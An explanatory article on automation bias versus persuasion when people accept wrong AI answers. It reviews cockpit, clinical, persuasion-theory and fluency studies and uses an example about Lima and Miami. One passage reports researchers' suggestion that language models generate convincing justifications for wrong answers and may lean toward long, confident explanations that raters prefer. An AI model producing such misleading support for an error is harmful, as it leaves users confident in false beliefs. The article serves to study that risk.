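# Automation bias or persuasion: why people accept AI answers that argue for themselves

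## What automation bias and persuasion meant before machines wrote arguments

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits named it in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in medicine, hiring and other work where people make decisions with a computer's advice. The machines in the early studies sounded an alarm, showed a reading or recommended an action in a few words. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead answer in confident prose, often with reasons, and give more reasons if the user objects.

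Accepting a wrong answer from a machine is an old kind of mistake, but it is harder to interpret when the machine argues for its answer. A person who believes a chatbot's wrong answer may have deferred to the machine, much as a pilot might obey a false alarm. Or the person may have read the argument, thought about it and found it convincing, which most people would call persuasion. The two are easy to confuse from outside because both end with someone believing a false thing that a computer produced. But they may call for different remedies. Advice to read the reasons could help someone who never looked at them, but probably not someone who read them and agreed.

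### Automation bias and overreliance

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1996. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of bias in hiring, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a cue is whatever the machine presents to the person, such as a light, a message or a suggested dose. The definition also names two resulting errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and a commission error is following a machine's instruction when it is wrong. Accepting a chatbot's false answer resembles the commission error.

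The word "replacement" makes the definition about how someone reached a decision, and in particular what they left out. A person can therefore show automation bias and still be right, if the machine happens to be right. A person can also follow a machine that is wrong without showing automation bias, if they checked for themselves but judged badly.

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, whatever the cause. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats it as a behaviour rather than a feeling or an attitude, but also includes giving a machine a task it should not have. The paper lists automation bias among several proposed explanations, along with complacency, the offloading of mental work, and product features such as an interface that never slows the user down. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*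 (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, uses the same core definition and warns that counting how often people agree with an AI does not reveal how its advice influenced them.

Many authors use "automation bias" and "overreliance" interchangeably. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review with a focus on healthcare, define automation bias as "the tendency to over-rely on automation", which makes it another name for the over-reliance it should explain. Even Ibrahim and colleagues include a cause in one definition of overreliance. To count cases in a database of 1,339 reported AI incidents, they defined it as relying on a system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". That definition would arguably exclude a user who carefully evaluated a bad argument and was still persuaded, even though that user also accepted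 a wrong output.

### The 1999 flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the founding experiments. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives a longer account of what is evidently the same experiment, since the sample and error rates match. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight sessions of a little over eight minutes on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker for their aircraft lined up with a moving target, which took more steady attention than anything else on the screen. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, 100 events in all. Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or get them wrong,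 and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The experimenters had built 12 failures into the aid, which gave no prompt on six events and called for an action that the gauges or the map contradicted on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, or 41%, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. Students without the aid had no directives to follow, so the 65% has no comparison group, and Skitka treats it as a description of how common the error is.

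Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. In the NASA report, they averaged 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid was usually right, so following it usually led to a correct response. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the six events on which the aid failed to give a prompt.

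The aid occupied one quarter of the screen, where it displayed a notice of an event and the response to make. Skitka mentions no reasons given for either, so the students were not complying because of an argument. Nor did they believe that the aid never failed. On average they guessed that its directives were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students followed more of the wrong directives if they thought that the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments. That looks like a sensible division of labour for somebody busy with a joystick, except that the reliable gauges were on the same screen.

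Professional pilots behaved similarly in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the experimenters reminded the pilots before the flight that they had five other indicators of an engine fire, and then triggered a false fire message. Virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had acted against their own view without anyone arguing them out of it, which makes this a clear case of deference without persuasion.

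The term "automation bias" is still somewhat ambiguous. Skitka separates two accounts of the commission error. People may never look at the other instruments, or they may look, notice the conflict and give the machine's reading more weight. Only the first is a shortcut in the ordinary sense, because someone who notices the conflict and sides with the machine has done some weighing, however lopsided. The boundary of the concept is therefore unclear even when the machine offers no explanation.

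### Counting abandoned judgements

To blame a machine for a person's error, researchers have to rule out that the person would have made it anyway. Medical researchers usually ask for one judgement before the advice and another with it, then count the cases in which someone abandons a correct first judgement to follow a wrong recommendation.

Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, had 26 general practitioners in Britain each write prescriptions for 20 simulated cases before and after seeing computer advice, which was wrong 30% of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3% after they saw the advice, but in 5.2% of the 520 cases the doctors switched from a right prescription to a wrong one.

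That figure understates the effect of wrong advice because it is a share of all 520 cases. Only about 156 of them came with wrong advice, and the doctors' first answers were right about half of the time, so wrong advice could have turned a correct answer into a wrong one in perhaps 79 cases. The doctors made that switch in some 27 of them, or about a third. This rough calculation assumes that their first answers were as accurate in the wrong-advice cases as in the others, which is likely because the study assigned wrong advice at random.

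In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. The experts first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI supplied only a number. In about 7% of the judgements, experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI, in line with the 6% to 11% reported in earlier medical studies. The two-week gap keeps people from simply remembering their first answer, but it also adds some noise, since an expert who estimates the same image twice may well give two different numbers even without AI.

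A study by Dratsch and colleagues compared how accurately radiologists read mammograms when given right and wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, each shown with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

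A bare label did that, so when a later experiment finds that many people accepted a wrong answer that came with an explanation, many of them might have accepted it without one. The explanation's effect is only how much it raises or lowers the acceptance rate, which can already be very high without it.

All these figures record whether wrong advice changed a judgement. They can be treated as measures of automation bias when the machine gives only a label or a number, because the output contains no argument that could convince anyone. If the machine also gives an argument, the same figures include people who weighed it and agreed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

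### Persuasion

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, without coercion. Most academic definitions are narrower. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) draw three conditions from communication and psychology textbooks: persuasion is intentional, does not coerce, and works through symbols, typically language. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, whom they cite, also includes the aim of changing beliefs, attitudes or behaviour in his definition.

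The condition about intention is hard to apply to machines, and researchers disagree about whether an AI can intend to persuade anyone. Language is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a fire message in a cockpit is also a symbol. Engineers put it there so that pilots would act on it, so on a generous reading even a false alarm could count as persuasion. There was little reason to worry about this in the 1990s, because nobody would have described a warning light as making an argument.

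The two terms also describe different sides of an exchange. Automation bias concerns what the receiver does, or fails to do, with a message, while persuasion concerns the message's effect and, on narrower definitions, the sender's aim. The same event can therefore fit both terms. A salesman may set out to convince a customer and succeed only because the brochure was thick and the customer never opened it. Theories of persuasion have long allowed for such cases, so automation bias and persuasion are not mutually exclusive. The more useful distinction is between accepting an answer without weighing the reasons for it and accepting it because the reasons seemed good.

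### Lima and Miami

Suppose that someone asks an AI whether Lima, the capital of Peru, lies west of Miami. It does not. Lima is at about 77° west and Miami at about 80° west, so Lima is some three degrees further east, almost due south of Washington, D.C. The AI gets it wrong, and its wrong answer could take any of these forms:

1. The bare answer: yes, Lima is west of Miami.
2. The answer with a reason: yes, because Lima is on the Pacific coast and Miami is on the Atlantic side.
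3. The defended answer: the user has seen the reason but doubts it, having heard that South America lies further east than North America. The reply grants the point about the continents. It adds that Lima is nevertheless on the Pacific edge of its continent while Miami faces the Atlantic, and concludes that the answer stands.

The supporting facts are all true. Lima is on the Pacific coast, Miami is on the Atlantic side, and South America lies further east than North America. The error is the unstated assumption that a city on the Pacific coast must be west of a city on the Atlantic side. This holds for Los Angeles and Miami but not for Lima, because part of South America's Pacific coast is further east than Florida. A reader could check each stated fact, find no error and still end up with a false belief.

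Suppose several readers began with the right answer, no, and changed to yes after seeing the answer with a reason. One stopped reading at "yes". Another saw that a reason followed and felt that an answer with a reason was probably sound. Another pictured the map, placed both cities on the correct coasts and drew the conclusion. The before-and-after measure counts each of them as one correct judgement lost. (It does not count a reader who had always imagined South America directly below North America and would have said yes unprompted.) The reader who stopped at "yes" clearly fits Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias. The reader who pictured the map fits it much less well, having thought about the reason and found it good, though without checking an atlas.

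When an AI gives only an answer, a reader who switches to it has little to go on except that the AI gave it. When the AI also gives a reason, and even more when it defends the answer against a doubt, the switch could have several causes, and the switch alone does not show which one led the reader to accept the answer.

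## How theories of persuasion separate reasons from cues

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with human speakers long before chatbots. By the 1970s, decades of experiments on persuasion had produced conflicting results. Expert speakers, for example, were more persuasive than non-experts in some studies, equally persuasive in others and less persuasive in a few. Two theories from around 1980 explain the conflict by proposing that people sometimes weigh a message's reasons and sometimes rely on a surface cue, such as who is speaking. A third theory, from 1999, treats both as the same process.

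### The elaboration likelihood model

The best known of these theories is the elaboration likelihood model of Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. Elaboration is the amount of thought someone gives to the content of a message. It involves relating the arguments to what the person already knows about the subject and using that knowledge to judge them.

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, assume that people want to hold correct views but cannot examine every message. How hard people think about a message depends on their motivation and ability. Motivation rises if the issue affects them personally, if they are responsible for the decision, or if they enjoy thinking. Ability depends on things like prior knowledge, freedom from distraction and a clear message. Careful thought needs both, so a patient reading about her own diagnosis may badly want to weigh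 the arguments but lack the medical knowledge to do it.

If motivation and ability are both high, a person examines the arguments and agrees if they prompt mostly favourable thoughts. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route to persuasion. If either is low, the quality of the arguments matters less and peripheral cues matter more. A peripheral cue is anything in the situation that can change someone's view without their thinking about the arguments, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Agreement that comes mostly from cues follows the peripheral route. The two routes are the ends of a scale. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, points out that cues may still affect people who think hard, and arguments may still affect people who do not.

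People who take the central route can still reach a wrong conclusion. Petty and Cacioppo compare them to a student who has prepared for a multiple-choice exam, relates each question to what he has learned, and can still get the answer wrong. The peripheral route can also involve careful thought. An unprepared student may reason at length that "a" is seldom the right answer, or that "c" has already come up twice, but none of this reasoning is about the subject of the exam. Similarly, someone who accepts an AI's next answer after working out how often it has been right may have thought quite hard and still be on the peripheral route.

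In the Lima example, the reader who pictured the map took the central route to a false belief. The reader who felt that an answer with a reason was probably sound used the reason as a cue. One way to tell them apart would be to replace the reason with a bad one, such as that Lima has more inhabitants than Miami. The reader with the map would object, while the other might well still say yes. (Researchers have since varied the quality of AI arguments in much this way.)

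But low ability does not necessarily make people easy to sway. In *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making for Topics Requiring Expertise*, Li, Chen and Demartini (2026) gave 30 students short texts, some of them AI-generated, about public controversies. Half the topics required some chemistry, and half the students were studying chemical or environmental engineering. The other students struggled to reason independently about the chemical topics, so they leaned on the texts' conclusions, which is consistent with the model. But they also tended to keep their original opinions. The researchers had fact-checked all the texts, so the study does not show whether these students would have accepted a wrong conclusion.

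### The exam experiments

To test the model, researchers have to vary how good the arguments are without changing anything a listener could notice at a glance. Shelly Chaiken (1980) came close to doing this. She gave students either two or six arguments, from either a likable or an unlikable speaker. Students who felt involved in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, regardless of how likable the speaker was. Students who did not feel involved responded to the speaker's likability rather than the number of arguments.

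Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, pointed out that anyone can tell six arguments from two without thinking about any of them, so the involved students, too, might have been responding to a cue. They therefore kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality.

Researchers told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor wanted policy recommendations, and asked them to rate the broadcast quality of recorded statements. Each student heard one recording, which proposed that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. Half of the students had read that the changes would come the following year, which would affect them, and half that they would come in ten years. Half heard strong arguments based on statistics and data, for example that such exams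 had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The others heard weak arguments based on opinions and anecdotes, for example that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The students also believed that the statement came from either a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school.

The table shows each group's average attitude to the exam in standardised units, where higher is more favourable. A separate group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

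| Recording | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, non-expert source | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, non-expert source | −0.58 | −0.64 |

On average across the rows, strong arguments raised attitudes by about 1.1 units among students who expected the exam next year and by 0.3 among the others. The expert source, by contrast, raised attitudes by about 0.1 units in the first group and 0.7 in the second.

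Petty and colleagues also asked the students to write down the arguments they remembered. Students with nothing at stake remembered as many as those who might soon have to sit the exam, so they had evidently been listening, but they thought less about what they heard. This matters for studies of AI because a user who can repeat an AI's reasons was not necessarily convinced by them.

This experiment's evidence for cues is weaker than its fame suggests. The interaction between relevance and expertise only just reached statistical significance. Among the students who expected the exam in ten years, neither group with an expert source differed significantly from the students who had heard nothing. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an exam the following year did. So the experiment is better evidence that people respond to good arguments when they have something at stake than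 that they follow experts when they don't. Later work on personal relevance has also been uneven. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, reports "somewhat unstable results" from earlier tests of whether relevance makes people think in an unbiased way, although its own two experiments lent the idea some support.

In a 1984 paper, Petty and Cacioppo returned to the number of arguments, again using the proposal for a comprehensive exam. *Top 10 reasons*, a later paper on strong and weak arguments, quotes some of the arguments they used. One strong argument was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams. One specious argument was that testing graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination. According to Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access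 to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, students who seemed to be relying on shortcuts agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Among involved students, the effect of adding arguments depended on whether they were strong.

The number of arguments does not always work as a cue. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports a later experiment that compared nine arguments with three, all of moderate quality, and found no significant main effect of number on any measure. This suggests that adding six more arguments is not a dependable way to win agreement. It hardly refutes the model, though, since number should matter mostly to people who are not involved in the issue.

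### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken developed her results into the heuristic-systematic model. Systematic processing is much like the central route. In heuristic processing, people apply a simple rule learned from experience, such as "experts can be trusted". Wood and colleagues describe how someone might learn the rule that length implies strength. If the good arguments a person has met were mostly longer and more detailed than the bad ones, the rule will often give the right result.

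The version of the theory that Chaiken published with Akiva Liberman and Alice Eagly in 1989 also explains when people stop thinking. For any judgement, a person wants a certain level of confidence, called the sufficiency threshold. They keep processing until their confidence reaches it, and prefer to get there with as little effort as they can, so they go on to the arguments only if a rule of thumb isn't enough. This makes them more likely to read carefully when the stakes are high, which raises the threshold, or when something makes them doubt the easy answer, which lowers their confidence.

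Suppose a reader thinks an AI is right about geography 90% of the time. That is enough for a casual question about Lima, so the reader can stop at "yes". A reader who has bet money on the answer may want to be 99% sure and will go on to read the reason about the coasts. The false assumption about the Pacific coast may then give this reader the extra confidence they wanted, even though the answer is wrong.

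Chaiken and her co-authors also differ from Petty and Cacioppo over whether the two kinds of processing compete. In the elaboration likelihood model, cues generally matter less as people think more. In the heuristic-systematic model, both can be at work together, and Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, summarise three ways in which they can combine:

- They can add up, as when a trusted AI gives a plausible reason and each makes the reader a little more confident.
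- Systematic processing can override the cue. A reader who remembers that Lima is almost due south of Washington, D.C. will probably reject the answer however much they trust the AI.
- The cue can bias the systematic processing. A reader who trusts the AI may look at the reason about the coasts and find it more complete than it is.

This kind of bias makes an AI user's mistake hard to classify. The user has thought about the reason, but judged it good partly because of its source.

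Most of the early experiments found overriding, as Chaiken and her co-authors acknowledged. They suggested that the usual design made addition hard to see because the source and the content conflicted in half of its conditions, which paired an expert with weak arguments or a non-expert with strong ones. Some evidence also suggests that caring about an issue can make people rely more on the source. In 1988, Sorrentino and colleagues found that people with a strong orientation towards certainty were more influenced by an expert when the issue was personally relevant, the opposite of the pattern in the 1981 experiment. Stiff also found the elaboration likelihood model too limited in a meta-analysis, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*. He preferred an account based on Daniel Kahneman's theory of attention, in which people's capacity increases with the demands on it, so an involved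 reader could attend to both the arguments and the source.

### One process instead of two

Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson accept that people think more about some messages than others, but deny that cues and arguments work by different processes. In their "unimodel", both are evidence, and a piece of evidence supports a conclusion only for someone who already holds a general belief connecting the two. In their example, an environmental specialist argues for a ban on the refrigerant freon because it destroys the ozone layer. A listener who believes that anything harmful to the ozone layer should be banned can reach the conclusion from the argument, and one who believes that experts' opinions are valid can reach it from the specialist's expertise.

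The Lima answer fits the same pattern. One reader reasons that what this AI tells them about geography is true, and it has told them that Lima is west of Miami. Another reasons that cities on the Pacific coast are west of cities on the Atlantic side, and Lima is on the Pacific coast. Both inferences are logically valid but rest on a false general belief. Kruglanski and Thompson would treat them as the same kind of inference.

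If that is right, it is puzzling that the 1981 experiment found such different effects for source and arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson attribute the difference to the source being easier to take in. The students first read a short description of who had written the statement, then listened to eight arguments in some detail. People who do not care much will use whatever is short and comes first. The pair reviewed 13 prominent experiments and found that the cue looked easier to process than the arguments in all of them, and also came first in nine.

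So they made the information about the source take more effort to process. Students read a one-page résumé of a man who supported the comprehensive exam, followed by a letter with six arguments. One version of the résumé presented him as an expert on university curricula, and the other as an expert on physical education for schoolchildren. On a scale from −4 to 4, students who might soon face the exam averaged 0.22 with the curriculum expert and −0.95 with the physical education expert. Among students at no risk of facing it, the source's expertise made no significant difference.

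In further experiments, all the students were involved, and some had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. The distraction eliminated the effect of expertise when the résumé took up a page, but not when the researchers cut it to about 50 words. A final experiment, with 174 students, did not vary the source. Students read two one-sentence arguments and then six longer ones. The quality of the long arguments mattered to involved students, while the quality of the short ones mattered to uninvolved students, which is how a cue is supposed to work.

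These results suggest that information about a source is not always a shortcut. For example, a page of statistics about an AI's accuracy in different subjects takes much more effort to use than one sentence about which coast Lima is on.

These experiments do not settle whether there is one process or two. The letter in the résumé experiments mixed weak arguments with strong ones, and the expert's reputation could have influenced how students read them. Both of the older theories allow for that. Kruglanski and Thompson checked by asking students to list their thoughts. Thoughts about the exam in general, and about arguments the students had come up with themselves, accounted for the effect of expertise, but thoughts about the letter's arguments did not. Kruglanski and Thompson conclude that this was not central processing, which seems too quick, because Petty and Cacioppo's definition of elaboration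 includes searching one's own memory and generating new thoughts about the issue. On that definition, the students were elaborating, with a bias towards the expert.

### When one variable can play several roles

The main criticism of the elaboration likelihood model is that it can seem to fit almost any result after the fact, because the same factor can play several roles. Petty and Cacioppo can call expertise a cue if it sways people who are not thinking, or say that it biased people's thoughts if it sways those who are thinking hard. Expertise can also lead people to think more, and some apparent cues can be arguments, as when an attractive person advertises a beauty product and her looks are evidence that it works.

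A related worry is how Petty and colleagues chose their strong and weak arguments. The strong ones had produced mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier group of students, and the weak ones mostly objections, so it is not very surprising that people who think about the strong arguments tend to agree with them. If they had not, a defender of the theory could have said that the arguments were not really strong. An argument chosen this way as "strong" may also be unsound. The reason about the coasts would probably seem strong to most readers.

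Petty replied in the 1990s that a variable's role depends on how much people are thinking. It works as a cue when they think little, and as an argument or a source of bias when they think a lot. In between, when they are unsure whether a message deserves attention, it helps them decide. A cue should make people more favourable whether the arguments are strong or weak, while a variable that makes people think more should increase agreement with strong arguments and reduce agreement with weak ones. Puckett and colleagues found the second pattern in 1983, when they compared socially attractive sources with unattractive ones.

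This is a fair answer if the researchers control the amount of thought, for example with distraction, or measure it separately. It does not help if they infer the amount of thought from the result they are trying to explain. Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to know where a person falls on the scale. The reason about the coasts could be an argument to one user and a cue to another, and it could prompt a third to check an atlas when they would otherwise have accepted the "yes".

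### Yielding to a cue is a kind of persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo define persuasion as any change in attitude that results from exposure to a communication, whether or not the sender intends it or the receiver weighs any reasons. A student who comes to favour an exam because a distinguished commission proposed it has been persuaded by the peripheral route. So has someone who changes their mind because an AI said so, which is also a typical case of automation bias.

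Some cases of automation bias are not persuasion even under this broad definition. The pilots who obeyed a false fire message changed what they did but not their attitudes. Applying the theory to the Lima example also stretches it somewhat, because Petty and Cacioppo use "attitude" to mean a general evaluation of a person, object or issue, and a city's longitude is a matter of fact.

Taking the peripheral route can be sensible. O'Keefe argues that when knowledge is specialised, relying on a credible source is often rational, particularly for someone who will not examine the details anyway. Petty and Cacioppo hold that views formed by careful thought, the central route, last longer, guide behaviour more and better resist counterarguments. If so, the central route has a drawback when the conclusion is false, because the reader who worked through the map may be harder to correct about Lima than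 the reader who read only the "yes".

There is some evidence that attitudes last longer when they are based on arguments rather than cues, but it is ambiguous. In a 1985 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker, differences in attitude lasted for 10 to 14 days among involved students but not among the others. However, the strong arguments always came from a prestigious source and the weak ones from an unprestigious source. Kruglanski and Thompson object that careful thought about either the arguments or the source could have made the attitudes last.

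Researchers began applying these ideas to algorithms before chatbots could argue. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied a program that estimated how positive or negative a person's writing was. One version showed only an overall score on a meter, while another also coloured each word to show how the program interpreted it. The colouring helped people who had no clear idea of how the program worked, but it could undermine the confidence of people who thought they already understood it, because they focused on the program's mistakes.

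To interpret such reactions, Springer and Whittaker drew partly on the elaboration likelihood model. Following earlier work on intelligent systems, they suggested that people process a system's output by the peripheral route as long as it matches their expectations, and switch to the central route when it surprises them. If that also holds for a chatbot's answers, users will give the least scrutiny to errors they already find plausible. For example, someone who imagines South America directly below North America will have little reason to examine an argument for the false claim that Lima is west of Miami.

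## How fluency, length and expressed confidence affect belief

An AI's answer can make an impression before the reader has weighed its reasons. It may be easy to read, long, or confident in tone, and chatbot answers are often all three. People loosely call such answers "fluent", but the properties are separate. "Lima is west of Miami" is short and easy to read. "I am certain that Lima is west of Miami" adds confidence but no reason. A page about the two coastlines is long, whether or not it reads well or sounds confident.

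The effect of one property of an answer is easily mistaken for the effect of another. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a conceptual article on overconfidence, describes an operations manager who has a language model translate his emails from Hebrew into Thai and sends them without checking. The article attributes this partly to the output's fluency, but the manager apparently cannot judge the Thai, so it can hardly have felt easy to read. Something else must have reassured him, perhaps the speed of the reply or his experience with earlier ones.

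### Ease of reading and the truth effect

Processing fluency is how easily someone reads and understands a text. Schwarz (2020) distinguishes the ease of perceiving a text, which depends on things like clear print, from the ease of understanding it. A chatbot's smooth prose would mostly affect how easily readers understand it, but the best-known experiment concerns how easily they perceive the text.

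Psychologists became interested in fluency because of the truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies' tendency to report larger effects, they estimated that repetition raises ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. One explanation is fluency: a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Repetition alone is a poor test of this explanation, because people may also remember the statement and treat having encountered it before as evidence.

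To test whether repeated statements seem truer because they are easier to process, Reber and Schwarz (1999) made statements easier to read without repeating them. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) describe this as the first test of that explanation. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, 229 undergraduates saw 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often than chance.

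The colour of a sentence has no bearing on where Osorno is, so no reason could have persuaded the students. But the effect was small. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016) estimates it at 0.13 standard deviations, about a third of the new estimate for repetition. The paper also cites other estimates for colour contrast ranging from about 0.1 to more than 1.5, some from quite different designs.

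Statements that are easier to read do not always seem truer. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but judged them no truer. A sudden switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements made no difference either, although a 2008 experiment had suggested it would. After combining their results with the published studies, they concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

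The effect can also reverse. Christian Unkelbach proposed in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) that people learn from experience to associate ease with truth. They probably hear the true version of a fact most often, because there is only one true version and many possible false ones. He had people judge statements that were obviously true or false, such as that Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher, and told them after each one whether they had judged correctly. The false statements always appeared in high contrast, which is easier to read, and the true ones in low contrast. When people then judged statements they were unsure about, they more often called the low-contrast ones true. Silva and colleagues found that this reversal was harder to teach with repetition than with colour.

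People therefore seem to learn what ease signals, much as they learn Chaiken's rule that length implies strength. If a chatbot's smoothest answers kept turning out to be false, its user might learn to distrust smoothness. But Unkelbach's participants had immediate feedback, whereas someone who accepts the answer about Lima may never find out that it was wrong.

Some experiments have changed the wording instead of the colour, which is closer to what a chatbot does. People have judged statements truer when they rhymed. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people more often believed trivia written in concrete language than in abstract language, but a later replication had inconsistent results. These experiments used short statements, so they don't directly show that people believe AI answers because the prose is easy to read. A direct test would present the same wrong answer and reasons in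 smooth prose and in awkward prose, with the same length and expressed confidence.

### How well readers judge AI answers

There is more direct evidence on length and confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied both in text from real language models. Their 301 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some groups saw exam-style multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia answered by GPT-4o. (All three models are old by now, so their accuracy says little about current systems.)

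The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants could not see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and generally overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. With GPT-3.5, the average gap between people's estimates and the model's actual accuracy was about 29 percentage points by the paper's measure, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

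Some of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions that covered a range of model confidence levels, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People probably expect higher accuracy from ordinary use, and a participant who assumed it here would have overestimated the models' accuracy even after reading carefully.

This problem does not affect the other main result, which concerns discrimination, or how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, while the readers' confidence was higher for it only 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the readers.

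One reason may be that the researchers first obtained the model's answer and then prompted it to explain that answer, so wrong answers came with supporting arguments just as right ones did. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, it may produce text that makes the answer look likely. They also suggest that training on human ratings influences the explanations, since people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. If so, length and apparent certainty may go together in AI text partly because raters like both.

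### Longer explanations

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied length and expressed confidence separately. The researchers prompted the models to write each answer in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence in it.

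People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it did not (a Bayes factor of 25). The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with short, nine-word ones, and the analysis moderately favoured no real difference between the two.

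Steyvers and colleagues infer that people read the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. This is plausible, but people who read every sentence could have produced the same results. A longer explanation usually contains more reasons as well as more words, and these participants knew little about the subjects. Like the reader who pictured the map in the Lima example, they could have thought hard about a case for a wrong answer, found it convincing and become more confident, without getting any better at spotting errors.

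To isolate length, researchers would have to add words that do not support the answer. An AI could follow its claim about Lima with a paragraph on the city's climate, for instance. If readers became more confident, they could not be responding to a better argument. The experiment shows that longer explanations raise confidence, but it leaves open how much of the increase is due to length itself. (The step from nine words to a short explanation is even less suitable, because it adds a reason where there was none.)

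### "I am sure" and "I am not sure"

Expressed confidence had a clearer effect. Readers' confidence fell at each step as the opening changed from "I am sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am not sure", with Bayes factors above 100 for all three models. According to Steyvers and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues had already studied reactions to such phrases, but in a simulated trivia task without real model output.

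The versions without explanations isolate confidence best, since "I am sure that the answer is A" and "I am not sure that the answer is A" differ only in the word "not". When the models also had to explain their answers, hedging often changed the content. In one question about two carts that collide and stick together, the right answer was that they have the same velocity immediately afterward. The long hedged explanation suggested that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who became less confident after this may have been responding to the bad argument rather than the tone. All the opening hedges were also in the first person, so the experiment does not show whether "it is unclear whether the answer is A" would work as well.

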